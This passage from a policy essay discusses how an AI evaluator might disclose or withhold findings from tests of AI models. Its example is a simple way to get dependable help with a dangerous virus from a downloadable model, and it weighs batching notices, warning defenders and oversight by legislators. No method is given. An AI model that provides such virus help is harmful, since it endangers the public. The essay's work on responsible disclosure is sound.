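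### When the existence of a finding is dangerous

The hardest case is one where publishing a single sentence would do harm. An evaluator might find a simple way to get dependable help with a dangerous virus from a model that anyone can download. Even if a notice reading "serious concern about biology" left out the method, would-be attackers would learn from it which model to try and that trying was worth the effort.

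Leaving out the notice isn't enough, because people can learn from its absence. Suppose that one test in 50 produces a finding this dangerous, that the evaluator always holds back those notices, and that one in ten of the others is late for ordinary reasons. When a notice is late, the chance that the test produced a dangerous finding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%, up from 2% before the notice was due, and it would be 100% if ordinary notices were never late.

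Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing notices in batches on fixed dates and by not announcing which downloadable models they will test. They can test these models without the developer's permission, so few people would know that a notice was missing. For a closed model, the evaluator can usually wait until the company has fixed the flaw and then publish the notice in a later batch.

The evaluator should leave the test out of its notices rather than issue a false all-clear, however good the motive. If a false all-clear came to light, nobody would have reason to believe the other notices. The evaluator should also tell the people who can act. In the virus example, these might include health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order, which could watch for suspicious purchases. Each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely, but if no defender knows, secrecy protects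 people only until an attacker finds the same trick.

The evaluator would have to tell cleared legislators and the inspector general at once about any finding it keeps secret. The secrecy should expire after perhaps six months unless the evaluator persuades them that the danger remains. Independent researchers can test the same downloadable model, so in many cases the finding wouldn't stay secret much longer than that anyway.

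The public would have to trust those few people completely, and couldn't tell a responsible silence from a cover-up. It would help a little if the evaluator published a yearly total of the findings it had withheld entirely, across all subjects and companies. The US government already publishes how many secret surveillance orders it obtains, without naming the targets. A total of one would give an attacker almost no useful information, while a jump to ten would give Congress and the press reason to ask questions.
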